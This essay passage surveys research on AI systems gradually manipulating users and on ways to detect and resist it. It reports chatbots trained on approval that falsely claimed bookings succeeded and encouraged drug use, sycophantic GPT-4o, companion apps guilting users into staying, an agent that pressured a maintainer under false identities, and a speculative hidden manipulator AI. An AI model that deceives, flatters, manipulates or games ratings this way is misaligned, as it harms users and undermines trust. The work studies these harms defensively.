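The longest follow-up in the studies cited here covers most of a year after a few short conversations, and the longest period of regular contact is four weeks. Nobody has randomly assigned people to years of advice from one AI. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

None of these trials combined a hidden aim with weeks of contact either. The month-long studies varied how warm or agreeable the chatbot was, but gave it no hidden aim, such as getting people to sell their house or leave their choir. The studies with hidden aims lasted one session. Over a longer period, hidden persuasion could become more effective as trust grows, or less effective as the person notices the same subject recurring.

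Predicting what a superintelligence could do is even harder. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation added 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend continued, persuasion would improve slowly, with a hundredfold increase in computation adding about 3.2 points. But they found no reliable trend among the models that developers had refined for public use. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently.

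AI persuasion has also improved quickly in practice. In OpenAI's 2024 test, spoken conversations with GPT-4o were 65% as effective as conversations with humans, and two years later AI systems were beating world-class debaters in writing. The tests were too different to calculate a growth rate from them. They also measured how well an AI can argue, and a superintelligence might rely less on argument than on choosing when to ask.

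No ethics board would approve a trial that secretly steered people away from their friends for five years, so evidence about influence over that length of time will have to come mostly from systems people already use.

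## What trained and deployed AI systems have done

Companies reward AI systems for clicks, approval and time spent, and a system can sometimes get more of these by changing people than by serving them. It may therefore end up manipulating customers, even though hardly any company would tell it to.

### How a reward for clicks can change the user

Suppose a website shows Ben one headline a day and scores a point when he clicks. He clicks on half the gardening headlines, but only 30% of the angry political ones. Seeing a political headline on Monday worries him, though, and makes him 80% likely to click on another on Tuesday.

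| Monday | Tuesday | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 1.0 |
| Gardening | Politics | 0.8 |
| Politics | Gardening | 0.8 |
| Politics | Politics | 1.1 |

A system that maximizes only the next click shows Ben gardening first, while one that maximizes clicks over both days shows him politics both times. The second system can find this sequence without any concept of worry, by trying different sequences on many readers and repeating whichever scored best. If the change in Ben lasts, 100 days of politics earn about 80 clicks, compared with 50 for gardening.

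The same sums would favor a site that gave Ben a lasting love of jazz, so they don't show whether a change was good for him.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that social media algorithms built to maximize clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, and that this may be adding to polarization. He reports no data, and "will learn" is too strong. A recommender has this incentive only if its training counts later clicks, and it must then separate the delayed effect of one headline from everything else that happened to the user that week. A system trained only to get the next click might still change the user, but by accident.

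Micah Carroll, Russell and others extended this idea in 2022, using simulated users to show how a recommender trained for long-term engagement could learn to shift people's tastes. In 2024, they compared eight possible goals for an AI that can influence what people want. Each goal either rewarded some influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use. Ben's case shows why choosing a goal is hard. By Tuesday he wants political news, so a system that serves his current wishes should supply it, but one that serves Monday's wishes could never introduce him to jazz.

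Testing the idea on a real platform requires the owner's permission. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that owners rarely give it because the results might embarrass them. It adds that even researchers with inside access had no generally accepted way to demonstrate manipulation.

### Training on approval

Training chatbots on users' ratings can create a similar incentive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

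Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising concerns about the weather in New York. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them.

One setup closely resembled Ben's case. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who did it had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers admit this setup was unrealistic.

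Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers also tried therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users would. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else normal advice. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll (2024) gives the example of Pedro, a user whose meth addiction appears in the chatbot's memory. A counselor would use that information to protect him, but training on his approval can teach the chatbot to use it to tell him what he wants to hear.

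Fictional manipulators also pick out vulnerable people, but this chatbot could identify them much more easily because the researchers had put hints in those users' descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that ratings can teach a chatbot to exploit people without anyone intending it. But the conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so it didn't test whether the chatbot could influence someone over months.

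A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it became strikingly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users who tried it before the full release had liked it.

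The flattery was obvious, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI's explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found, but the company had changed several things at once, and outsiders can't check which ones mattered. Nothing about the episode suggests that the model had any aim beyond winning approval. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to learn how a year of such flattery would affect people.

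### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users in their experiment to approve of harmful replies, but real people sometimes approve of them too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot Claude over about a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations.

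The researchers consider a conversation disempowering if it moves someone toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what a person values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also counted cases in which the user showed signs that it had happened.

| What the AI raters found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
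|---|---|---|
| A user in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Risk was highest in conversations about personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development.

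In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. Other users immediately regretted sending romantic messages that Claude had drafted, because the words didn't sound like their own. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first, which recalls the earring's advice about breakfast.

The user usually took the first step. Most often, someone looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely made things up outright. False beliefs tended to grow during a conversation, whereas people who asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly kept asking for the same kind of help. Sharma and colleagues argue that such effects compound over time, but they could only examine conversations individually.

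Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. They also rated conversations above average when they had adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. Users may therefore give a harmful conversation a lower rating only when they notice the harm.

Some developers' training may not pass these preferences on. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers and helps developers train a chatbot. It had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Using a broader standard than users' approval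 seems to have prevented the drift that Williams and colleagues saw, but not to have corrected the disempowering behavior already present.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The study can't show whether the problem is getting worse, because the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Anthropic also studied its own product and used its own models as raters. Over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

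None of this is evidence that Claude had a hidden aim. Agreeing with a frightened person can do harm even when it is only a habit.

### Users drawn into shared delusions

A false belief can also grow across many conversations. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that ChatGPT told a 53-year-old Californian she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lives. She already believed in past lives but at first thought this claim was crazy. She found it more convincing as the chatbot kept insisting on it. She says she never asked ChatGPT to play a role.

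Adele Lopes collected 115 cases from Reddit for a LessWrong post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Typically, someone came to believe that they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and began posting its messages online. Many of these AI characters wrote repeatedly about spirals and produced prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. In 35 cases, the user started a project such as a website or an online community.

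Lopes found almost no such cases before 2025 and a sudden increase in April 2025. Lopes suspects that an update to GPT-4o in late March caused the increase. The timing fits, but Lopes had no access to OpenAI's records.

A second post, *How AI Manipulates*, follows one conversation from July 2025. A man began with a prompt circulating in an online community built around a mystical chatbot. When he asked what ChatGPT knew about him, it responded with a cold reading, a series of guesses that fit nearly anyone. It then told him it had found one lost part of his personality after another, each with its own story and usually a small ritual. The first parts were harmless, such as a forbidden joy. Later ones offered him magical thinking and finally a new identity as someone who acts in the world.

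When he grew upset because the rituals seemed to work for other people but not for him, ChatGPT made up a story that explained the problem away. He later promoted the project on Reddit and LinkedIn and started a fundraiser, which raised nothing.

This case is closer to fictional gradual manipulation than any of the others. Each step made the man more willing to take the next, as each pill does in the Gandhi thought experiment. Lopes thinks the chatbot may have been making him bolder because it could act in the world only through him. A reader replied that ChatGPT was playing a character and adding whatever the user seemed to enjoy. The role-play explanation is simpler because it doesn't require ChatGPT to have an aim that lasts beyond the next reply, but the transcript is consistent with both. The man took the story seriously, so it would have made little difference to him which explanation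 was right.

Lopes found the cases by looking for people who posted in public, so chatbots that urged users to publish were more likely to turn up than ones that urged secrecy. The transcript stood out because it seemed to go beyond flattery, and Lopes found no other like it. Lopes loosely estimates that 2,000 to 10,000 people were affected and says it's unclear how manipulative the typical case was.

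There is also no comparison group. Heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism seemed to be the strongest predictors, and some of these people might have found a guru instead. But Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations at random and also found Claude confirming users' claims to be prophets or gods. So chatbots do sometimes encourage such beliefs, though nobody knows how often the beliefs last.

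When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, its users campaigned to get it back and succeeded within days. Lopes wonders whether the model helped bring this about or was just lucky. The model's popularity alone may explain the campaign. In 1985, customers made Coca-Cola bring back its old recipe simply because they liked it.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

In most of the conversations above, the AI gave people more of what they seemed to want. Some companion apps instead resist when a user says they want to leave.

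De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* because a goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye. The researchers then ran a scripted test 200 times on each of six popular apps. In each run, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, the script supplied a goodbye, and two of the researchers judged the app's reply.

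In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match its results.) Most often, the reply complained that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight of the manipulative replies used language of restraint, such as describing grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used emotional manipulation.

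To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies tested kept people longer than the polite one, but not because people were enjoying themselves. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many seemed to stay out of politeness.

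The "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. Replies that use guilt might. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions an earlier study by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. These users may find it harder to end a conversation than experiment participants who have no such relationship.

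In another experiment, people read one of these replies and said how they would feel about the app. Pleading and grabbing made them more inclined to stop using it. The "one more thing" reply did not have this effect, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The tactic that held people longest therefore lost the app almost no goodwill, which could make it attractive to a company.

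The audit couldn't show why the apps wrote what they did. Companies earn more when people stay, so they may have designed or trained their companions to discourage users from leaving. But in three of the apps, including PolyBuzz, the script talked to popular fictional characters. A possessive boyfriend character might grab the user's arm because such characters do so in the fiction the model learned from. The long-term effect is also unknown. An extra 82 seconds is a short time, and nobody followed these people to see whether they used companion apps more the next month or quit out of annoyance.

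### Which parts of the stories have appeared

Several of the methods in the stories now have real counterparts, but they have appeared separately, in different systems.

| Method in the stories | Closest real case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out vulnerable people | Training on simulated approval | The descriptions hinted at who was vulnerable |
| Using affection to keep someone | Companion apps | The measured effect lasts a minute or two |
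| Taking over everyday decisions | The most dependent Claude users | Users asked for it, and the advice was often poor |
| Changing someone's identity in small steps | The July 2025 transcript | One unusual case, with no clear aim |
| Making the alternatives worse, as CelestAI does to Lars | None of these | |
| Pursuing a hidden aim for years | None of these | |

Some AI agents also deceive people outside a chat window. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

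The most important thing missing from these cases is a stable hidden aim, which would make small influences keep pushing in the same direction. Ben's website has a fixed target, but its builders know what it is. The companion apps' replies require no plan beyond delaying one goodbye. In the July 2025 transcript, the chatbot's apparent purpose might have been just the plot of a story it was making up as it went along.

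Companies also replace their models often, which makes such an aim harder to sustain. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and first retired it 15 months later. A chatbot with a secret five-year plan for Ana would have to pass it on to several successors, as Agent-4 does in "AI 2027".

But a company's goals can outlast its models. If Ana's assistant runs on four different models in five years, and the company trains each of them to keep her talking, each may learn to discourage her from going to choir. The later ones would also inherit her calendar and diary. Together, the four models could change her life as much as a single patient manipulator would, even though none of them had a plan for her. With present systems, this seems more likely than a secret plan, but no study has followed anyone long enough to find out whether it happens.

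These studies would probably also have missed a secret plan. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in isolation, so Ana's 1,800 conversations would have looked like 1,800 separate cases, nearly all harmless. De Freitas and colleagues started a new conversation for every goodbye. The studies found no years-long aim, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

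## How gradual manipulation could be recognised

If Ana's assistant had a secret plan, she would have to spot its effects among the ordinary ups and downs of her life. She already enjoys choir less when she has a cold and more when the choir sings Bach, so a small push from the assistant would be hard to notice.

### Why one person sees little

Suppose Ana rates every Thursday, from 0 to 100, how much she wants to go to rehearsal. Her ratings typically vary by σ around her usual level, and the assistant's remarks lower each rating by δ. The average of n independent ratings varies by only σ/√n, so the drop becomes easier to detect as ratings accumulate. By a common rule of thumb, the drop is noticeable once it is twice that variation, so she needs about (2σ/δ)² ratings.

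If δ is a tenth of σ, she needs 400 ratings, which would take nearly eight years at one every Thursday, and she resigned long before then. Someone who collected one rating from each of 400 users could detect the same push in a day.

The real task would be harder than this illustration, which assumes that Ana knows exactly what her usual level is without the assistant and that her weekly ratings are independent. In practice, one gloomy winter can lower ten ratings in a row. Even with 400 ratings, a push of this size would pass the threshold only about half the time. She would need nearly 800 ratings for an 80% chance.

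The person surveying users needs a comparison group that the assistant hasn't influenced. That group's average varies too, so each group would need about 800 people. The survey also works only if the assistant pushes users in the same direction. If it kept some users talking by making them anxious and others by calming them down, their average anxiety might not change. Their hours of use would still rise, so it helps to measure something a manipulator would want from everyone.

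In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the changes in people's beliefs after one conversation had a standard deviation (σ) of about 22 points. With that much variation, detecting an average push of 1 point would take about 1,900 people if the baseline were known, or about 3,900 in each of two groups.

If the weekly pushes added up without fading, Ana's rating would fall by 2σ in 20 weeks, and a good diary would show the drop clearly. But a new job or a dull conductor could cause the same drop, so she couldn't tell from the diary why it happened.

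### Turning the clues into tests

Susan Calvin inferred a hidden plan from errors that kept hurting the Machines' opponents. Ana could test a similar suspicion by listing her assistant's next ten mistakes, including harmless ones, and noting who gained from each. Past mistakes would be less reliable evidence, because the ones she remembers are probably those that harmed her. If each new mistake were as likely to help her as the company, all ten would help the company only about once in 1,000 tries. Even that result could have an innocent cause. For example, an assistant that learned about products mostly from shops' websites would overrate them without any plan.

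Advice that steadily narrows a person's alternatives is hard to judge, since a good adviser also stops suggesting things the person dislikes. One check is to ask for the alternatives before asking for a recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested AI models whose instructions hinted that a flight costing about twice as much as the alternative was sponsored. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. If a recommendation changes once the options are compared, it probably wasn't based on their merits. A more capable system could leave the best option out of the table, so the person would also need a list from another source.

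An assistant can also narrow a choice through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with 40 simulated shopping tasks. An AI choosing for the shopper picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after a question designed to favor that product. One narrow measure could miss the slant, but checking whether the whole conversation had covered the shopper's needs revealed it. Ana could similarly look for questions her assistant never asks. For example, it may often ask how tired she is but never whom she would see at rehearsal.

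Discouraging outside opinions is a familiar sign of a controlling partner, but a doctor who tells a patient to ignore an online forum may be helping her. In "Ex Machina", Ava was right to warn Smith about Nathan. An assistant is more suspect if it objects to anyone who might disagree than if it objects to particular sources for reasons Ana can check. Ana could mention that she plans to ask her sister, and later her doctor or a rival assistant, and see whether it finds something wrong with each of them.

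Ana might also notice that the assistant's reasons keep changing while its recommendation stays the same. In March it tells her to skip rehearsal because she is tired, and in May because the music is dull. This can be innocent too, because good advice often has several reasons behind it, and someone who refutes one argument for wearing a seat belt will soon hear another. A friend could test this by asking the same question from a new account, saying that she sleeps well after singing and loves the music. If the assistant still advises staying home, tiredness and dull music probably weren't the real reasons.

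### Whether people notice by themselves

Most people in experiments don't notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed an instruction to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or by describing one hotel warmly and its rival in one flat sentence. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative. The table compares their results with those of two experiments on hidden aims and sponsored books.

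| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, money | Mentioning an ulterior motive unprompted | 13%, or 29% when the AI had a list of tactics |
| Sabour and colleagues, personal conflicts | The same | 8%, or 10% with the list |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Reporting bias in answer to a question | 22%, or 15% when the AI concealed its aim |
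| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Flagging at least one manipulative message | 20% |

Sabour and colleagues didn't ask the participants in their study about ulterior motives, so more participants may have had doubts they didn't mention. But 76% to 87% called the manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the honest one.

People also remember things that never happened. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 people who had seen no "AI" label later reported having seen one. Participants' suspicions in the book experiment were more reliable. When they said the openly promotional chatbot was biased and named the books it had favored, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

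Noticing a tactic doesn't guarantee resisting it. Participants in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed the advice in 77% of cases. They flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but still followed the advice in 73% of cases. Some would have taken the same suggestions from an honest chatbot, so these rates overstate the effect of the manipulation. The hotel choice is clearer evidence, because half of the participants who received no warnings or training chose the hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings, although they could check both on Google.

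Crude manipulation is easier to recognise than subtle manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) first tested a manipulative chatbot on 12 volunteers, who often noticed the manipulation. A notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it might be manipulative, probably helped them. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for their main experiment.

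Influence that looks like a convenience may be especially hard to notice. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) gave people biased AI autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about social issues. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's views moved toward the AI's position, and most didn't realize it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons.

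Researchers can also tell people how an AI tried to influence them and see whether they change their minds. This resembles Christman's test of whether someone would still accept a desire after learning where it came from. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, roughly a third of participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar. That share fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, so most who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have chosen well despite the sales pitch, or grown attached to the book they chose.

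### How well automated judges do

An automated judge could check all 1,800 of Ana's conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had an open AI model check each exchange for the five tactics in their script. Its labels matched the script on 92% of turns in a trial run and about 80% during the experiment. For each participant who received no help, it missed about one of the ten scripted manipulations and raised about five alarms on the other 18 turns.

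Those results come from conversations in which more than a third of the chatbot's messages were meant to be manipulative. Suppose only one message in 100 is manipulative and the judge makes errors at the same rates. In 1,000 messages, it would catch about nine of the ten manipulative ones and raise about 265 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 30 would be right, and a user who checked them all would probably soon start ignoring them.

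An experiment by Shen and colleagues showed that suspicious wording is also a poor guide to influence. The best existing score they tested was an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, and its correlation with how far people's beliefs moved was only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. When AI models predicted people's new ratings directly, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.46. Part of that may come from knowing the earlier ratings, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

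### Comparing what happens to people

Shen and colleagues therefore recommend "belief impact auditing", which means measuring how people change instead of looking for suspicious words. The simplest version uses a record of their judgements from before the influence began. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people first judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then repeated the task while seeing a biased AI's answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Because the researchers had recorded people's earlier judgements, they could show that contact with the AI made them more biased.

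On her first day with the assistant, Ana could have written a page about what singing meant to her and what would be a good reason to stop. She would have had to leave it with a friend, because the assistant keeps her diary. Rereading it five years later might shock her, but it would show only that she had changed, and people's interests change in five years even without manipulation.

Researchers could find the cause by randomly assigning people to different assistants and comparing their lives a year later. A company could do this fairly cheaply by giving a new version to half its users first. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison over a much shorter period in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In their study, 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judged the writers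 without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent and socially privileged when they used AI. A reader could hardly have spotted this from one paragraph. Presumably nobody designed the AI to make people sound privileged, so a consistent slant doesn't prove that there is a plan.

Such comparisons have no neutral baseline, because every assistant has to mention some things and leave others out. If two assistants both encourage people to stay at home, comparing them will show no difference. Including a group without an assistant would help, but people willing to go a year without one may be unusual, and their friends would still be taking advice from assistants.

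Auditors could instead pool thousands of conversations and look for a common direction. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* did this and found that the chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. The chatbot also added more warnings to the other books, and conversations with more of these warnings were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. When the chatbot had to conceal its aim, the difference in length shrank to 29 words.

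Those researchers knew which books were sponsored because they had selected them at random. An auditor of Ana's assistant would have to guess what it was trying to achieve. If the auditor tested 100 possible aims, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five would look suspicious even if the assistant were honest. The auditor would then have to test those again on new conversations.

Privacy limits this method too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. To detect a five-year plan, an auditor would have to link one person's conversations across those five years, which would reveal far more than any single conversation. A judge that ran on Ana's own computer could keep the text private and share only counts, such as how often the assistant discouraged her from going out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues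 chose an open model partly to make local use possible, although their prototype ran on their own server.

Testing with simulated users, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, avoids the privacy problem. But such tests could miss a system that steers people only after they have trusted it for years, because the simulated users would be new to it.

### A system nobody knows about

All these methods require investigators to know which system to examine. In his monologue *An "Observatory" For a Shy Super AI?*, the podcaster Rob Reid (2024) asks whether people might already be living "in ignorant coexistence with a shy super AI".

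Reid imagines a manipulator that wants much more computing power and focuses on the few people who can pay for it. Many leaders of AI companies once took the dangers seriously and expected to proceed in small steps. The manipulator has to make it seem like the obvious next move to go from half a billion dollars to $100 billion computing clusters. Reid points out that railroads and chip factories also came to cost that much in today's money, but over a far longer period.

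His story suggests two traces to look for: spending on computers that grows faster than earlier technologies can explain, and a change of mind among a few powerful people that would benefit a hidden AI. Both have ordinary explanations. AI became useful, investors expected large profits, and each company feared falling behind. Cautious people may also change their minds when staying cautious could mean losing their company.

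An investigator could check whether leaders changed their minds before or after the evidence changed, or whether those who relied most on AI advice changed more. But with 20 leaders and a standard deviation of 22 points, even an investigator who knew the baseline perfectly could detect only a push of about 10 points or more. And nobody could find 20 similar leaders for comparison whom the hidden AI had not influenced.

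One could also look for stranger signs, such as an anonymous programmer with superhuman skill. In the LessWrong discussion *what are the chances that superhuman agents are already*, a reader asks why anyone hiding such an agent would let it reveal itself through obvious contributions to public code. Even ordinary social media bots hide behind many accounts and writing styles.

This makes the broad hypothesis impossible to refute, because oddities are treated as traces of the hidden AI and their absence as proof of how well it hides. For the same reason, no observation can support the hypothesis. If Reid's spending is equally likely to rise with or without a manipulator, the rise should not make anyone more confident that one exists.

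Narrower claims of gradual manipulation can be refuted. Suppose someone claims that popular assistants make people favor more spending on AI by at least 1 point per conversation. An experiment could randomly assign 100,000 people to use these assistants and another 100,000 to discuss something else with a system known not to promote that view. This could detect an average shift of about 0.2 points, so if it found none, the claim would almost certainly be false. The assistants could still be causing a smaller shift, or targeting only the 20 people who approve the spending.

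## How gradual manipulation could be resisted

People can guard against gradual manipulation without first detecting it, because most defences work against any adviser that pushes someone in one direction for years, whatever its reasons.

### Rules that Ana could set

Suppose Ana had given her assistant some rules on the first day, before it had any influence over her.

| | The assistant may | It may not | Ana's rule for herself |
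|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Compare prices and pay regular bills | Recommend investments or move savings | Wait two weeks before spending over $1,000, and ask her sister |
| Friendships | Keep dates and remind her of birthdays | Write to her friends or comment on whether to see them | Go to choir unless she is ill, and consider leaving only at the end of a season |
| Politics | Explain what a proposed law contains | Recommend a candidate or bring up politics | Read two newspapers that disagree |

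The choir rule works like the fence that stops Gandhi at five pills. Ana decides about choir once a season instead of every Thursday, so the assistant has far fewer tired evenings to exploit. Writing her own messages would also have kept her closer to the other singers, who could have told her they missed her.

Waiting helps because influence fades. If a fifth of what remains fades every week, as one of the results on political opinions roughly implies, 64% of the influence is left after two weeks and 41% after four. But waiting achieves little if the assistant renews its influence every morning, so Ana shouldn't discuss the purchase with it in the meantime.

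Waiting also filters out moods. If Ana felt like quitting choir on one Thursday in ten, and each week's mood were independent of the last, the chance of her feeling like it four weeks running would be 1 in 10,000. Real moods can last for weeks, so the actual chance would be higher, but still much lower than one in ten.

Ana's sister remembers what Ana was like before she started using the assistant. She may have her own motives, such as wanting Ana to babysit, but Ana has known her long enough to take them into account.

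Keeping friendships free of AI advice also gives Ana practice at deciding for herself. Even experts' skills can fade quickly without practice. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without it. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but the drop is consistent with skills fading from disuse. When Ana does want advice on a decision, she could write down her own answer before asking.

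The weak point of all these rules is that Ana can change them. An assistant trying to keep her at home could propose one reasonable exception after another, starting with one for a concert that clashes with an early flight. She could ask her sister to approve every change.

A much more capable persuader could obey every rule about what the assistant may say and still get its way, because those rules cover only the methods Ana thought of. It might suggest an earlier bedtime for her health, or find her an excellent pottery class on Thursdays, and never mention the choir. "Go to choir unless ill" is a sturdier rule because it specifies the result, so Ana doesn't have to foresee the method. The drawback is that if in October she really does come to hate singing, she will spend some miserable Thursdays at choir before the season ends.

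### Warnings and inoculation

Training people to resist manipulation is an alternative to restricting what an AI says. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that exposure to a weakened form of persuasion could build resistance to it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments that found robust effects, including some resistance to arguments the training hadn't covered. It also describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulative techniques. The videos made viewers only about 5% better at recognising the techniques, which is useful across millions of people but gives each person little protection.

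Warnings about AI persuasion have had larger effects. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. All 3,208 participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views, and some received the warning first. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

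Labeling a chatbot as AI does much less to limit its influence than showing people its instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The label probably made little difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make written messages less persuasive either, although nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

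Practice may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of an AI going through training were less likely to give in to a persuasive AI afterwards. Compared with other participants, they also judged an AI that gave honest hotel recommendations to be more truthful, so the exercise didn't simply make them suspicious.

Flattery is harder to warn people about. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout that said the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment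 could have missed a small benefit, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give people a false sense of protection.

I think the results differ because the political chatbots argued against what most participants believed, so participants who had been warned could look for flaws in the arguments. The flattering chatbot told people what they already wanted to believe, which gave them much less reason to look. Ana's assistant is closer to the flattering chatbot, since it agrees with her that she is tired.

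These warnings also came just before or during one short conversation. After five years, Ana would probably rarely notice a banner. And somebody has to know about a hidden aim before anyone can disclose it. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive knows whom his AI serves, but he has strong reason to write a reassuring label.

### Second opinions and second signatures

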